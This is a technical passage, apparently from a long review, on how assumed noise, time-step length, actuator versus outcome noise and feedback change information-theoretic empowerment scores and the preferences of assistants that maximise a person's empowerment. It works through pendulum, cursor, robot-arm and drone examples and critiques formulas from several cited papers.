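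The square root of 2πe is about 4.1, so as long as the range is several times the noise, the effective number of options is roughly the range divided by four standard deviations. If a table is 1 metre wide and the error in the arm's end position has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the estimate is 3.6 bits, or about 12 options. It rises to 24 options at 1 centimetre and to about 240 at 1 millimetre. A noise-free model with a continuous joystick would give infinite empowerment in all three cases. Each halving of the noise adds about one bit, so an assistant that misjudges the person's precision by a factor of two will be off by about one bit in the empowerment of a single movement.

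This kind of noise also restores the difference in empowerment between a puck in the syrup and one outside it. Outside the syrup, the puck's speed after ten steps can be anywhere in a range of about 26 units. Outcome noise of 0.1 units reduces empowerment there from 23.2 bits to 6.0 bits, or about 63 options. In the syrup, the range shrinks to 0.026 units while the noise stays the same, so empowerment is at most about 0.01 bits. An assistant that models this noise therefore has a reason to get the puck out of the syrup.

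Noise also reduces the gain from a longer horizon. Going from ten to twenty steps doubles the deterministic score but raises the estimate with noise only from 6.0 to 6.4 bits. The range of speeds widens only from 26 units to 35, because the table slows the early pushes down.

Salge and colleagues (in their 2012 paper) use a closely related formula. They don't limit the commands to a range but to an average power, which means a limit on their mean square, and for a single outcome the capacity is then

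E = ½ log₂(1 + v/s²)

where v is the largest variance in outcomes that the person's commands can cause. The fraction v/s² is the signal-to-noise ratio. Some limit on the commands is necessary, since with commands of any size the person could space the outcomes so widely that no amount of noise would matter. Salge and colleagues chose this one because it makes the problem tractable, and they expect other limits to suit real robot motors better. A joystick with hard stops, for example, has a range.

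To handle several outcomes at once, the calculation replaces the true dynamics near the current state with a linear approximation and divides the available power among independent directions of movement. This takes less than a second for a whole map of pendulum states, while the sampling method takes days once the horizon exceeds two steps. The linear approximation becomes unreliable when the dynamics change suddenly, such as when an arm bumps into an object.

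The resulting values can be surprisingly small. In one pendulum map, empowerment ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, or between 1.15 and 1.26 options. An agent guided by these differences still swung the pendulum up and held it there. The agent uses empowerment to rank states, and values well below one bit can rank them just as well as values equivalent to millions of options.

### Slicing the same second more finely

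A programmer has to decide how often the simulated person gives a command. In a noise-free model, splitting the same second of movement into more and shorter commands can increase the computed empowerment without limit, even though it shouldn't make the person more capable.

Consider an invented cursor that the person controls for one second through n commands of equal length. Its final position is

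x = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ

where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. They are almost equal, but friction makes the early commands count very slightly less, so that no two sequences of full-left (−1) and full-right (+1) commands end in the same place. A deterministic model then counts 2ⁿ options, which is 2 for a single command, about a million for 20, and more than 10¹⁵ for 50.

Now add outcome noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.1 to the final position, and let the commands take any value as long as their mean square is at most 1. The standard deviation of a weighted sum can't exceed the weighted sum of the standard deviations, which is 1 here for every n. The person reaches this maximum by picking one value and holding it for the whole second. So v = 1, and the capacity is

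½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) ≈ 3.3 bits

no matter how finely the programmer slices the second. Someone limited to full-left and full-right commands can't do better than this, since their commands have a mean square of 1 as well. At n = 20, therefore, the deterministic model counts a million options where the noisy one allows at most ten.

The result is different if the programmer puts the noise on the commands and gives each one an independent error of the same size. Let that error have a standard deviation of 0.5. With one command the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, and capacity is 1.2 bits. With n commands, the errors partly cancel, their combined variance falls to 0.25/n, and the capacity becomes

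½ log₂(1 + 4n)

which is 2.7 bits at n = 10 and 3.8 bits at n = 50. It has no upper limit. A programmer who changes the simulation from ten commands a second to a hundred adds 1.6 bits and makes the simulated hand steadier, although the line of code that sets the noise still says 0.5.

| Commands per second | Noise-free count | Outcome noise fixed at 0.1 | Error of 0.5 on every command | Error fixed per unit of time |
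|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 bits | 1.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.3 bits | 2.7 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 3.3 bits | 3.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 bits | 3.8 bits | 1.2 bits |

The problem comes from assuming that each error is independent of the one before, however short the interval between them. A hand that has drifted to the right is usually still to the right a fiftieth of a second later. A model with independent errors can still give consistent results if the modeller specifies the noise per unit of time, as in the last column. This is usually done with a Wiener process, a random drift whose accumulated variance is proportional to the time that has passed. If the drift adds a variance of 0.25 over the whole second, it must add 0.25/n during each command. A command that lasts 1/n of a second moves the cursor by only 1/n of its value, so the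 error on the command itself needs a variance of 0.25n. At n = 50 this is a standard deviation of 3.5, which is large compared with the typical command size of 1, but each error acts for only a fiftieth of a second. The total variance over the second is the same for every n, so capacity stays at 1.2 bits.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, model noise as a Wiener process and set the control signal's power for the whole period instead of for each step. They also add observation noise to the end state, which determines how finely the model distinguishes outcomes. In the December 2022 preprint, they tested whether the size of the time step still mattered by computing a pendulum's maximum empowerment over half a second with steps that were four times shorter at each stage. The value approached a fixed number as the steps shrank.

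*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) avoids slicing for linear systems with Gaussian noise by deriving the capacity directly in continuous time, for an agent that observes only part of the state. It also shows that empowerment depends on the system's time constant, a measure of how quickly the system responds and how long the effect of a push lasts. The puck is a simple case, since the effects of early pushes fade and extra steps add little to its range of speeds.

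A fixed noise level can cause the opposite error if the number of commands stays the same while their length changes. Salge and colleagues kept the noise variance at 1 and the horizon at four commands, and varied the length of each command. Shorter commands have less effect relative to the noise and cover less of the future. At every power level they tried, at least one command length led the agent to swing the pendulum up and balance it, while others led it to let the pendulum hang or keep it swinging. These runs differed only in how the agent computed empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone likewise found that the noise, the step length and the horizon have to suit one another. They knew of no systematic way to set them, so they used trial and error for each task.

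## Can the assumed noise level change what the assistant prefers?

Noise can change which situation the assistant prefers because it lowers some situations' scores far more than others. Only the differences between scores affect the choice, so if noise took two bits off every score, the assistant would behave exactly as before.

Suppose a person drives a small robot along a straight line, either in a room 1 metre long or in a hall 100 metres long (the numbers are invented). In the room, the robot can stop at points 0.1 millimetres apart, which makes 10,000 positions, or 13.3 bits. In the hall, the points are 10 centimetres apart, which makes 1,000 positions, or 10.0 bits. An assistant using a noise-free model therefore prefers the room. Now suppose the robot's final position has an error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in both places. The range-over-noise estimate from the previous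 section gives the room about 2.3 bits, or five options, and the hall about 8.9 bits, or nearly 500, so the assistant now prefers the hall. The preference switches once the standard deviation exceeds about a quarter of a millimetre.

The room ranked higher only because its steps were so fine, and even slight noise makes such steps indistinguishable. Noise can also reverse the ranking of two situations when the commands are continuous and step size plays no role. The model behind the fast approximation that Salge and colleagues introduced in 2012 shows how.

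### The linear Gaussian model

Near the current state, the model treats the outcome as a linear function of the commands plus Gaussian noise:

S = TA + Z

A is the list of commands, S is the list of final state variables, and Z is the noise. T is a matrix whose entries give the change in each state variable per unit of each command. The commands have a limited total power P, the sum of their mean squares.

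A single command usually affects several state variables. Pushing a pendulum, for example, changes both its angle and its speed. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, finds combinations of commands that don't interfere with one another. Each combination moves the end state in its own direction, at right angles to the others, and T scales each combination by a factor called a singular value, τ. If all command sequences of a given power form a sphere, T turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the singular values give the relative lengths of its axes.

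Each direction then acts as a separate channel with a gain g = τ². The gain is a square because power is a mean square, so stretching the commands by a factor of 3 multiplies their variance by 9. If the noise has the variance s² in every direction, empowerment is

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ/s²), where P₁ + P₂ + … = P

The maximisation divides the total power P among the directions. A little extra power in direction i adds bits at a rate proportional to 1/(Pᵢ + s²/gᵢ), so the best division makes Pᵢ + s²/gᵢ equal in all directions that receive any power. Engineers call this water-filling, because it is like pouring an amount of water P into a tank whose floor has one step per direction, at height s²/gᵢ. The depth of water above each step is the power for that direction, and a direction whose step rises above the surface receives none.

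For example, let the gains be 4 and 1, with a total power of 1. At a noise variance of 1, the steps have heights of 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of water fill the tank up to the higher step, and the remaining 0.25 units spread evenly over both. The stronger direction receives 0.875 and the weaker one 0.125, which gives an empowerment of 1.17 bits. At a noise variance of 2, the steps have heights of 0.5 and 2. All the water now stays on the lower step, and empowerment falls to 0.79 bits. The noise level therefore affects how many directions contribute to empowerment and how much each contributes.

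Salge and colleagues, Tiomkin and colleagues, and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) all print this formula with unsquared singular values, but the values should be squared. The same mathematics describes radio links with several antennas, and *Secure Identification for Gaussian Channels and Identification for Multi-Antenna Gaussian Channels* (2020) gives the gain as the squared singular value divided by the noise variance. The method that Salge and colleagues use for unequal noise also requires the square, because they divide each outcome by the standard deviation of its noise, and only squaring turns that standard deviation into the variance that the formula needs. The mistake may be confined to the printed formula, since a program could still have used the right gains.

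The model remains in use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the observed outcome to imitate a realistic sensor and keep the capacity finite, then applies water-filling. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) also add a small amount of noise to the final state to keep the capacity finite. Noise added for this purpose doesn't describe how precisely a person can move their hand.

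### Where two states change places

Suppose an assistant can put a robot arm in one of two invented states. In state X the arm runs on a rail, and the person controls one direction with a gain of 9. In state Y the arm moves over a table, and the person controls two directions, left-right and forward-back, with a gain of 4 each. The total power is 1 in both states. In Y, water-filling gives each direction half of it because the gains are equal. The scores are

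E(X) = ½ log₂(1 + 9/s²)

E(Y) = 2 · ½ log₂(1 + 2/s²) = log₂(1 + 2/s²)

They are equal when 1 + 9/s² = (1 + 2/s²)², which simplifies to s² = 0.8.

| Noise variance | State X | State Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.91 bits | 7.65 bits | Y |
| 0.1 | 3.25 bits | 4.39 bits | Y |
| 0.8 | 1.81 bits | 1.81 bits | equal |
| 4 | 0.85 bits | 0.58 bits | X |
| 100 | 0.06 bits | 0.03 bits | X |

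When noise is low, the person can produce many distinguishable outcomes in each direction, and using a second direction multiplies that number. When noise is high, splitting the power evenly between two directions makes the effect in each barely detectable, so it's better to put all the power into one strong direction.

Assuming the wrong noise level can now make the assistant choose the wrong state. If the real noise variance is 4 but the assistant assumes 0.1, it picks Y, and the person has 0.58 bits of empowerment instead of 0.85. If the real variance is 0.1 but the assistant assumes 4, it picks X, and the person loses 1.14 bits. For this pair of states, overestimating the noise reduces empowerment more than underestimating it. The formula with unsquared singular values would put the crossing at 1 instead of 0.8, so an assistant using it would choose wrongly at any noise variance between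 0.8 and 1.

### When the ranking stays the same

For some pairs of states the assumed noise makes no difference to the order. *MIMO Channel Shaping and Rate Maximization Using Beyond-Diagonal RIS* (2024), another paper on radio links, gives the two extremes of the capacity formula. When noise is very large, all the power goes to the strongest direction, and

E ≈ g₁P/(2s² ln 2)

States then rank by their largest gain. When noise is very small, the power spreads evenly over all k directions that the person can control, and

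E ≈ (k/2) log₂(P/(k s²)) + ½ log₂(g₁g₂…gₖ)

The noise appears only in the first term. If two states have the same noise and the same number k of controllable directions, this term is the same for both, so their ranking depends only on the product of their gains. That product measures the volume of the region the person can reach. Halving the standard deviation of the noise adds k bits to both scores and doesn't change their order.

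So the ranking doesn't change if the noise is equal in all states, acts on the same number of controllable directions in each, and is small compared with the signal in even the weakest direction. *Optimal Transmit Covariance for Ergodic MIMO Channels* cautions that high power at the transmitter doesn't guarantee that the signal will be strong compared with the noise in every direction at the receiver. When it is, the exact division of power hardly matters, which the paper compares to "a very deep pool, with tiny pebbles on the bottom".

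At very low noise, differences in the number of directions a person controls can produce strange preferences. For example, state Y could be replaced with a state in which the person controls two directions with a gain of only 0.01 each, so that a command of size 1 moves the arm 0.1 units, compared with 3 units in state X. Few people would choose this state, yet it scores higher than X when the noise variance is below about 0.000003, because each halving of the noise adds two bits to its score and only one to the score of X. A modeller can create such a direction by accident. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix to select the parts of the state that an agent seeks to control. If an assistant's designer selected a variable that the person can barely influence, it would count as a full direction at low enough noise.

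When two states have at most two directions each and the same noise and power, comparing their strongest gains and the products of their gains shows whether the noise level can change which one scores higher. If one state has both the larger strongest gain and the larger product, it scores higher at every noise level. If one has the larger strongest gain and the other has the larger product, their ranking reverses at some noise level. For example, state X has a strongest gain of 9 and state Y has 4, but the product is 0 for X, which has no second direction, and 16 for Y. If both states have only one direction, the one with the larger gain scores higher at every noise level. With continuous commands, the hall therefore scores higher than the room at every noise level, and the preference for the room came entirely from counting steps.

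The assumed noise level can change the assistant's behaviour even when the ranking of states by empowerment stays the same. The assistant's reward usually includes other things, such as the time or risk of moving the arm, which it weighs against the gain in empowerment. State X has 0.27 bits more empowerment than state Y at a noise variance of 4, but only 0.03 bits more at 100. If each bit adds one point to the reward and moving from Y to X reduces the reward by 0.1 points, the assistant moves to X at a variance of 4 but stays in Y at 100.

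### The case for dropping the noise term

Since the noise entropy is the same number in every state when the noise is the same, a program that only compares states can leave it out. Chung and colleagues do this correctly. Their score is

E = max ½ ln |Σ|

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the end state. This matrix still includes the noise. The omitted term, ½ ln |Σ_noise|, is a constant, so the ranking is exact. For the two arm states, this score gives the same crossing at 0.8. Their simulated one-legged hopper used the score to get up from a fall without a task-specific reward. It settled into a crouch, which scored higher than standing fully upright.

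Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, take the idea further and remove the noise from the calculation altogether. C-STEP, short for Continuous Space-Time Empowerment, is a reward for training robots to navigate safely. Daubt and Redder start from the infinite scores that deterministic models give in continuous spaces. They imagine adding a small amount of noise W, with the same variance everywhere, to the outcome g of the agent's actions. Empowerment is then

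E = max h(g + W) − h(W)

The second term doesn't depend on the state, so the paper concludes that the states with the highest empowerment are the same whatever the noise. It redefines empowerment as the largest possible entropy of the noiseless outcome, h(g), which equals the logarithm of the volume of the region the agent can reach.

The first term of their equation mistakenly has h(g) instead of h(g + W). The difference between the two depends on the state, and they agree only in the limit as the noise goes to zero.

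For example, suppose a person can steer a robot to any point in a strip 10 metres long and 10 centimetres wide, or to any point in a square with sides of 1.2 metres. The square has the higher volume score because its area is 1.44 square metres and the strip's is 1. If the position error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in each direction, the square provides about 5.1 bits of empowerment. The length of the strip alone provides 5.6 bits, so the assistant's preference reverses. The strip is only two standard deviations wide, so the noise is not small in that direction.

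The volume score also can't compare states with different numbers of directions. A line has no area, so state X would score minus infinity and rank below Y at every noise level. This is less of a problem for a drone in open space, which can usually move in all directions. The assumption of equal noise is harder to defend in navigation. C-STEP first selects the simulated trajectories that avoid a collision and then measures the volume of their end points. Real disturbances act along the way, and near a wall they can turn a safe trajectory into a crash, so noise does the most harm in the places that the method is meant to identify as dangerous.

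The assumed noise may also affect preferences through the task reward. Daubt and Redder multiply this reward by log(cV), where V is the reachable collision-free volume and c sets the degree of safety. Since log(cV) = log V + log c, c adds a constant to the log-volume, just as the discarded noise term did. Adding a constant doesn't change a ranking by log-volume alone, but it can change the ranking once the program multiplies the score by a task reward. A small c has the same effect on the formula as a large assumed noise. If V is a three-dimensional volume in cubic metres, c = 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres, c = 1 to 24 centimetres and c = 0.5 to 30 centimetres. The match is only formal, because Daubt and Redder don't interpret c as noise, and errors this large aren't small compared with the space a drone can reach in one second.

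Daubt and Redder tested these three values of c in a drone simulation with 100 maps. The success rate was 82 per cent with the task reward alone, 89 per cent with c = 10, 92 per cent with c = 1 and 99 per cent with c = 0.5. With c = 1, the drone spent 73 per cent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than with the task reward alone, and took 18 per cent longer to get past. With 100 maps, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The gap between 89 and 99 per cent is more convincing, though they report no significance tests and list them as future work. The results support rewarding room to manoeuvre, but they don't show that the noise level is irrelevant, since behaviour changed with c, which can stand in for it.

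### Noise that differs between states

The assumption of equal noise also fails when other people or machines are nearby. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, extended the linear Gaussian model to such cases. Their program simulates many action sequences from a given state and computes how the actions and outcomes vary together. From this it derives the matrix T and the noise for that state. It then rescales the outcomes so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and applies water-filling as before. After rescaling, a direction with a gain of 9 and a noise variance of 4 has a gain of 2.25, so it ranks below a direction with a gain of 4 and a noise variance of 1.

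The experiment used two disc-shaped agents on a flat surface. The first agent accelerated constantly and could turn by up to 45 degrees at each step. The second started out heading towards the first, and then either turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first agent's model could predict, or stayed still. For each starting position, the program ran all 625 possible four-step sequences, with five possible turns at each step, ten times each.

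The first agent's empowerment dropped considerably where it might collide with the randomly moving agent, much less where the other agent was predictable, and only slightly where the other agent was fixed. The researchers then let the first agent always choose the turn that led to the highest empowerment. Most of its trajectories ended in a collision when the other agent moved predictably, but only three did when the other agent moved at random. A collision with the predictable agent reduced the first agent's empowerment much less, because it bounced off undamaged and its model could predict where it would end up.

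The estimated noise also includes the part of the motion that a linear model can't fit. With a predictable or fixed second agent, all ten runs of a sequence were identical, yet the scores were finite, so the noise in those cases must come from this poor fit. A sudden bounce can therefore lower the score even when the simulation predicts it perfectly. This doesn't explain the difference between the random and the predictable agent, because both had the same collision mechanics.

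Salge and colleagues also stress that the assumed noise depends on how well the model predicts the other agent, regardless of how regular that agent's behaviour really is. A better model would lower the assumed noise and let the first agent move closer. They suggest that a robot following a person could use empowerment to keep its distance, because people are hard to predict. An assistant that computes a person's empowerment in this way might steer the person away from anything it models badly, such as a crowd or an unfamiliar machine, even if the person knows how to deal with it.

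### Three behaviours of one pendulum

The most detailed experiment on changing rankings is the pendulum sweep in the 2012 paper by Salge and colleagues. As described in the previous section, command length alone could decide whether the pendulum balanced upright, kept swinging or stayed down. The sweep also varied the power P. Both parameters ran from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and each run started with the pendulum hanging at rest. At each moment, the controller simulated holding each of several accelerations for half a second, then chose the one that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

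Very short commands could leave the pendulum stuck partway up, where gravity balanced the motor, because the score rose towards the top and the controller didn't let the pendulum drop back to gain speed. With somewhat longer commands, the pendulum sometimes reached the top too fast and overshot.

Changing the power changed the ranking of the states themselves, which Salge and colleagues call inversion. They compared maps of empowerment at powers of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. With commands of 0.7 seconds, hanging straight down had low empowerment at low power, but a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around that position as the power increased. This kept the pendulum down in runs with higher power. Their explanation also accounts for the crossing of X and Y. At low power only the strongest direction matters, but at higher power the second one matters too. In their survey chapter, they add that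 an agent with weak motors has to manoeuvre into a good position, while one with strong motors can stay at the bottom because it can reach everything from there.

The power sweep also shows the effect of assumed noise, because the formula depends only on the ratio P/s². Salge and colleagues kept the noise variance at 1, but raising the power fivefold has the same effect on the map as dividing the noise variance by five. Their four maps therefore also apply to a power of 1 with noise variances of 10, 2, 1 and 0.2.

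The behaviour is harder to interpret, because P also set the strength of the simulated motor. The controller chose among evenly spaced accelerations, and the largest was the square root of one command's share of P. A run with higher power therefore had both a different map and a stronger motor. A clean test of assumed noise would have kept the motor the same and changed only the noise in the map. The runs that differed only in command length avoid this problem, but they don't vary the noise.

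A real pendulum also might not show this inversion. Salge and colleagues suspected that it reflects a real change, because it roughly coincided with the motor becoming strong enough to lift the pendulum without swinging it first. But their matrix comes from a calculation that holds the speed and the pull of gravity constant during each command. For commands of 0.7 seconds and an assumed pendulum length of 1 metre, the matrix gives gains, apart from a common factor, of 305 and 0.56 for the upright position and 197 and 3.3 for the hanging one. The upright position has the largest single gain, but the hanging position has the larger product of gains, so the two must swap ranks in empowerment at some noise level.

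A pendulum of this length takes two seconds to complete a full swing, so 0.7 seconds is about a third of a swing. With steps this long, the calculation multiplies the size of a small swing by about 2.4 at each step, whereas a real frictionless pendulum's swing would stay the same size. The hanging position therefore looks much easier to influence than it is. When the same linearised equations are solved exactly, the upright position has both the larger strongest gain and the larger product, so its empowerment is higher at every noise level. For this length, the inversion comes from the coarse time steps. Salge and colleagues warn that long steps and high power make the linear approximation worse.

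## Does it matter where the noise enters and whether the person can correct it?

Most of the continuous methods described so far add noise to the outcome. In their 2012 paper, Salge and colleagues suggest inaccurate sensors as a possible source of this noise. A person's imprecision, however, affects the command. In their later survey chapter, they describe the noise term as covering both acting and sensing, but a term with a fixed size can't represent both, because the effect of an error in the command depends on how strongly the machine responds to commands, which differs from state to state.

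### Noise on the command and noise on the outcome

To include both kinds, the linear Gaussian model of the previous section needs an actuator noise ε inside the brackets:

S = T(A + ε) + Z

Along each of the independent directions, T simply multiplies by a singular value τ:

S = τA + (τε + Z)

Let P be the variance of the intended commands, N_ε the variance of the actuator noise and N_z the variance of the outcome noise. With the gain g = τ², the intended part of the outcome has a variance of gP. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to gN_ε + N_z. Their sum is still Gaussian, and the usual formula gives

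E = ½ log₂(1 + gP / (gN_ε + N_z))

Dividing the fraction's numerator and denominator by g gives P/(N_ε + N_z/g). A higher gain reduces the contribution of the outcome noise but doesn't change N_ε. E therefore stays below ½ log₂(1 + P/N_ε) at any gain, which is the continuous counterpart of the upper limit that slips impose in the button-press case.

The following table uses P = 1 and N_z = 0.01. The numbers in all of this section's worked examples are invented.

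| Gain | Outcome noise only | Actuator noise of variance 0.25 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.73 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 1 | 3.33 bits | 1.14 bits |
| 10 | 4.98 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 1.16 bits |

Raising the gain tenfold makes the arm move ten times as far for the same command. If the model contains only outcome noise, this increases the effective number of options from about 10 to 100. If the person's commands also have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the number stays at about 2.2.

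Under both models, the person needs a more responsive machine when the gain is low. Actuator noise begins to dominate once gN_ε exceeds N_z, which happens here at a gain of 0.04. An assistant that models both kinds of noise would therefore still free an arm that hardly moves, but it would gain almost nothing from making a responsive arm more responsive.

### A reward for sensitive controls

Some assistants can change the gain directly, for example by amplifying the person's joystick movements. An assistant that models only outcome noise would calculate that making the joystick ten times as sensitive adds 3.3 bits of empowerment. Suppose the person tries to stop the arm within 1 unit of a target with a single command. At a gain of 1, the arm's error has a standard deviation of 0.51 units and the person succeeds 95 per cent of the time. At a gain of 100, the standard deviation is 5 units and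 the person succeeds 16 per cent of the time.

Modelling the actuator noise removes the reward for this change but doesn't add a penalty, and the score even rises by 0.02 bits. Capacity depends on the size of the errors relative to the range, and both have grown tenfold, so the person has about the same number of options spread over ten times the distance. This helps someone who wants to reach the far end of a bench and makes picking up a pill much harder, but the score is the same in both cases.

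*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things that matter to none of the person's possible goals, even when another interface would let the person attain all of those goals. This result doesn't depend on noise. A better noise model can't fix the problem because the assistant may be counting precise control over things irrelevant to the person's goals.

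Putting actuator noise into the existing software is easy, because the rescaling step of Salge and colleagues also works for noise that is correlated between state variables. For a person with equally noisy, independent commands, the programmer only has to replace the fixed noise covariance with

N_ε TTᵀ + N_z I

where Tᵀ is the transpose of T and I is the identity matrix. The program has to recompute this for every state, because T changes from state to state. After the rescaling, each direction has a gain of g/(gN_ε + N_z), which can never exceed 1/N_ε.

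### Why an upright pendulum scores so well

An unstable state magnifies whatever the person does, like a sensitive joystick. For example, if a pendulum 1 metre long is upright and at rest, a single push, typically 0.2 radians per second in size, tilts it by 8.4 degrees after half a second, because gravity adds to the push. If the pendulum is hanging down, the same push moves it by only 3.7 degrees in that time, because gravity works against the push.

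Suppose an assistant considers only the angle after half a second, with an outcome noise of 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree. The upright pendulum then scores 2.88 bits and the hanging one 1.74. If the push also has an error half its typical size, the scores are 1.12 and 0.98 bits. The upright position still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 1.14 bits to 0.14 because gravity magnifies the error in the push by the same factor as the push itself.

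The gap between the models widens further ahead in time. After one second, a typical push has tipped the upright pendulum about 42 degrees from vertical. The score is 5.2 bits with outcome noise alone, compared with 1.16 bits when the model includes actuator noise. Most of those 5.2 bits come from telling apart the stages of a fall.

In the experiments of Salge and colleagues, the agents that swung a pendulum up and balanced it had a noise term of the same size in every state. That was reasonable, since their simulated motors executed each command exactly. The 2012 paper explains the agents' preference for the upright position by describing it as a good place to start if the agent has to reach many states reliably. For a person with an unsteady hand, however, the upright position widens the range of reachable states without making the person's choice among them more reliable.

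### When actuator noise is the only noise

With N_z = 0, the formula for a single direction becomes ½ log₂(1 + P/N_ε), and the gain disappears completely. The same holds without the linear approximation. If the end state depends on the executed commands in an invertible way, anyone who knows the starting state can work out the commands from the end state. The end state then contains exactly as much information about the person's intentions as the executed commands do:

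I(A;S) = I(A;U)

The right-hand side depends only on the person, so every state has the same score. The sliding puck, with slips as the only noise, was one example.

In the linear model, the map of scores can be flat even if nobody can recover every command. The pendulum calculation of Salge and colleagues uses four successive commands but only two state variables, angle and speed. The last two commands alone can set both variables from any starting state. If each command has an independent error of variance N_ε and there is no outcome noise, water-filling gives

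E = log₂(1 + P/(2N_ε))

for every angle and every speed. With P = 1 and N_ε = 0.25 this is 1.58 bits, whether the pendulum is upright, hanging or spinning. The assistant has no reason to move it anywhere.

Replacing the outcome noise with actuator noise doesn't solve the problem, because an arm that shifts by a thousandth of a millimetre would then score as high as one that moves freely. The model needs some outcome noise to set how large a difference in the result must be to count, and actuator noise to set how precisely the person can choose among results.

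### Watching the cursor

All of these scores are open-loop. If the person watches the arm and corrects it, an early error need not survive to the end.

Suppose a person moves a cursor along a line for 100 steps, by up to 1 unit in either direction at each step. The cursor can end anywhere in a range of 200 units. Each step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. If the person doesn't watch the cursor, the variances of the errors add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the final position has a standard deviation of 5 units. The estimate from range and noise is then 3.3 bits, or about 10 distinguishable positions.

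A person who picks a target and watches the cursor can use each command to cancel the error in the one before. Only the error in the last command remains, because no later command can correct it. The final error is about 0.5 units, and the estimate rises to 6.6 bits, or nearly 100 positions.

The second figure assumes that the person sees the cursor's exact position after every step. It also ignores the limit on how large each correction can be. About one error in twenty is larger than 1 unit, so a single command can't always cancel an error. Near the edges of the range, the person needs almost every command at full strength to get there and has none to spare for corrections. Leaving out the outermost 10 units on each side lowers the estimate by only 0.15 bits. The range formula is also approximate and can be off by up to 1 bit.

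In this model, a person who watches and corrects the error as they go reduces it by a factor of √n over n steps, which adds about ½ log₂ n bits of empowerment. The gain is 1 bit over 4 steps and 3.3 bits over 100. An assistant that uses an open-loop model, which leaves out this correction, therefore underestimates the person's empowerment most at long horizons.

This can change what the assistant does. Suppose it can replace free steering with a menu of 32 preset positions from which the person can select without error. The menu gives the person 5 bits of empowerment. An open-loop assistant would compute 3.3 bits for free steering and replace it with the menu, while an assistant that accounts for the person watching would compute 6.6 bits and leave the controls alone.

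### When feedback makes little difference

Salge and colleagues conjectured in 2013 that using closed-loop sequences would change little in most scenarios, and left testing this to future work. The conjecture is plausible for many of the worlds in which researchers had tested empowerment by then.

Without noise, feedback doesn't let a person reach any more end states. Someone who knows the starting state and the rules can predict every later state, so observing those states tells them nothing new. Any plan of the form "if the cursor is here, do this" produces one fixed sequence of commands, which the person could have chosen in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the open-loop and closed-loop values are equal in a deterministic example.

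The gain from feedback can also be small in a noisy world if the horizon is short. The two-step cursor from an earlier section, with one command in ten reversed, had an open-loop empowerment of 0.80 bits. If the person sees where the cursor is after the first move, they can correct a slip when aiming for the middle square, and they reach it 90 per cent of the time instead of 82. Seeing a slip doesn't help them reach an outer square, because there aren't enough moves left. The best closed-loop strategy yields 0.89 bits, a gain of less than a tenth of a bit.

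Joystick control differs from these cases because the person makes many small movements whose errors accumulate, so the conjecture is least likely to hold there. Salge and colleagues also credit Capdepuy with an example in which feedback increases empowerment, but they don't say by how much.

### Directed information

Closed-loop empowerment needs a different formula because, when actions can depend on earlier states, ordinary mutual information also includes the world's influence on the person.

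Suppose a lamp turns on or off at random and then stays that way. The person has two buttons that aren't connected to anything. They look at the lamp, then press the left button if it is on and the right button if it is off. Their choice of button always matches the lamp's final state, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit, even though the person has no control over the lamp.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, gives a formula for two actions that avoids this mistake:

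I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂ | S₁, A₁)

The first term measures how much information the first action gives about the end state. The second measures how much the second action adds for someone who already knows the first action and the state in between. Both terms are zero in the lamp example. The person makes the first press before the lamp has done anything, and the second press adds no information for an observer who knows the lamp's state after the first step.

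If every state along the way counts as part of the outcome, the corresponding sum is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁)

James Massey introduced this quantity, called directed information, in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. It never exceeds the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the states, and the two are equal when the person ignores the intermediate states. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over all rules for choosing each action based on what has happened so far.

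Capdepuy also separates feedback from context, which is what the agent knows before it starts to act. One of his examples is an XOR gate, which works like a button that toggles a light. Someone who can't see whether the light is on has no control over whether it ends up on. If they know its state beforehand, they have 1 bit of control. The standard formula for E(s) already includes this kind of knowledge because it fixes the starting state s, whereas feedback arrives only once the person is moving. After setting out the formulas, Capdepuy's thesis covers only single steps or sequences without feedback.

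Later work has made the closed-loop version easier to compute and more common. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) derives a recursion that computes the directed information from actions to states step by step, without listing every sequence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from directed information because it is more general than the open-loop definition.

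### Counting the path or the destination

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues maximise the directed information from a person's actions to the whole trajectory, because the person in their model observes the state while acting. They note that this value is at least as high as both the open-loop value and the value for the end state alone, and call it the most generous choice.

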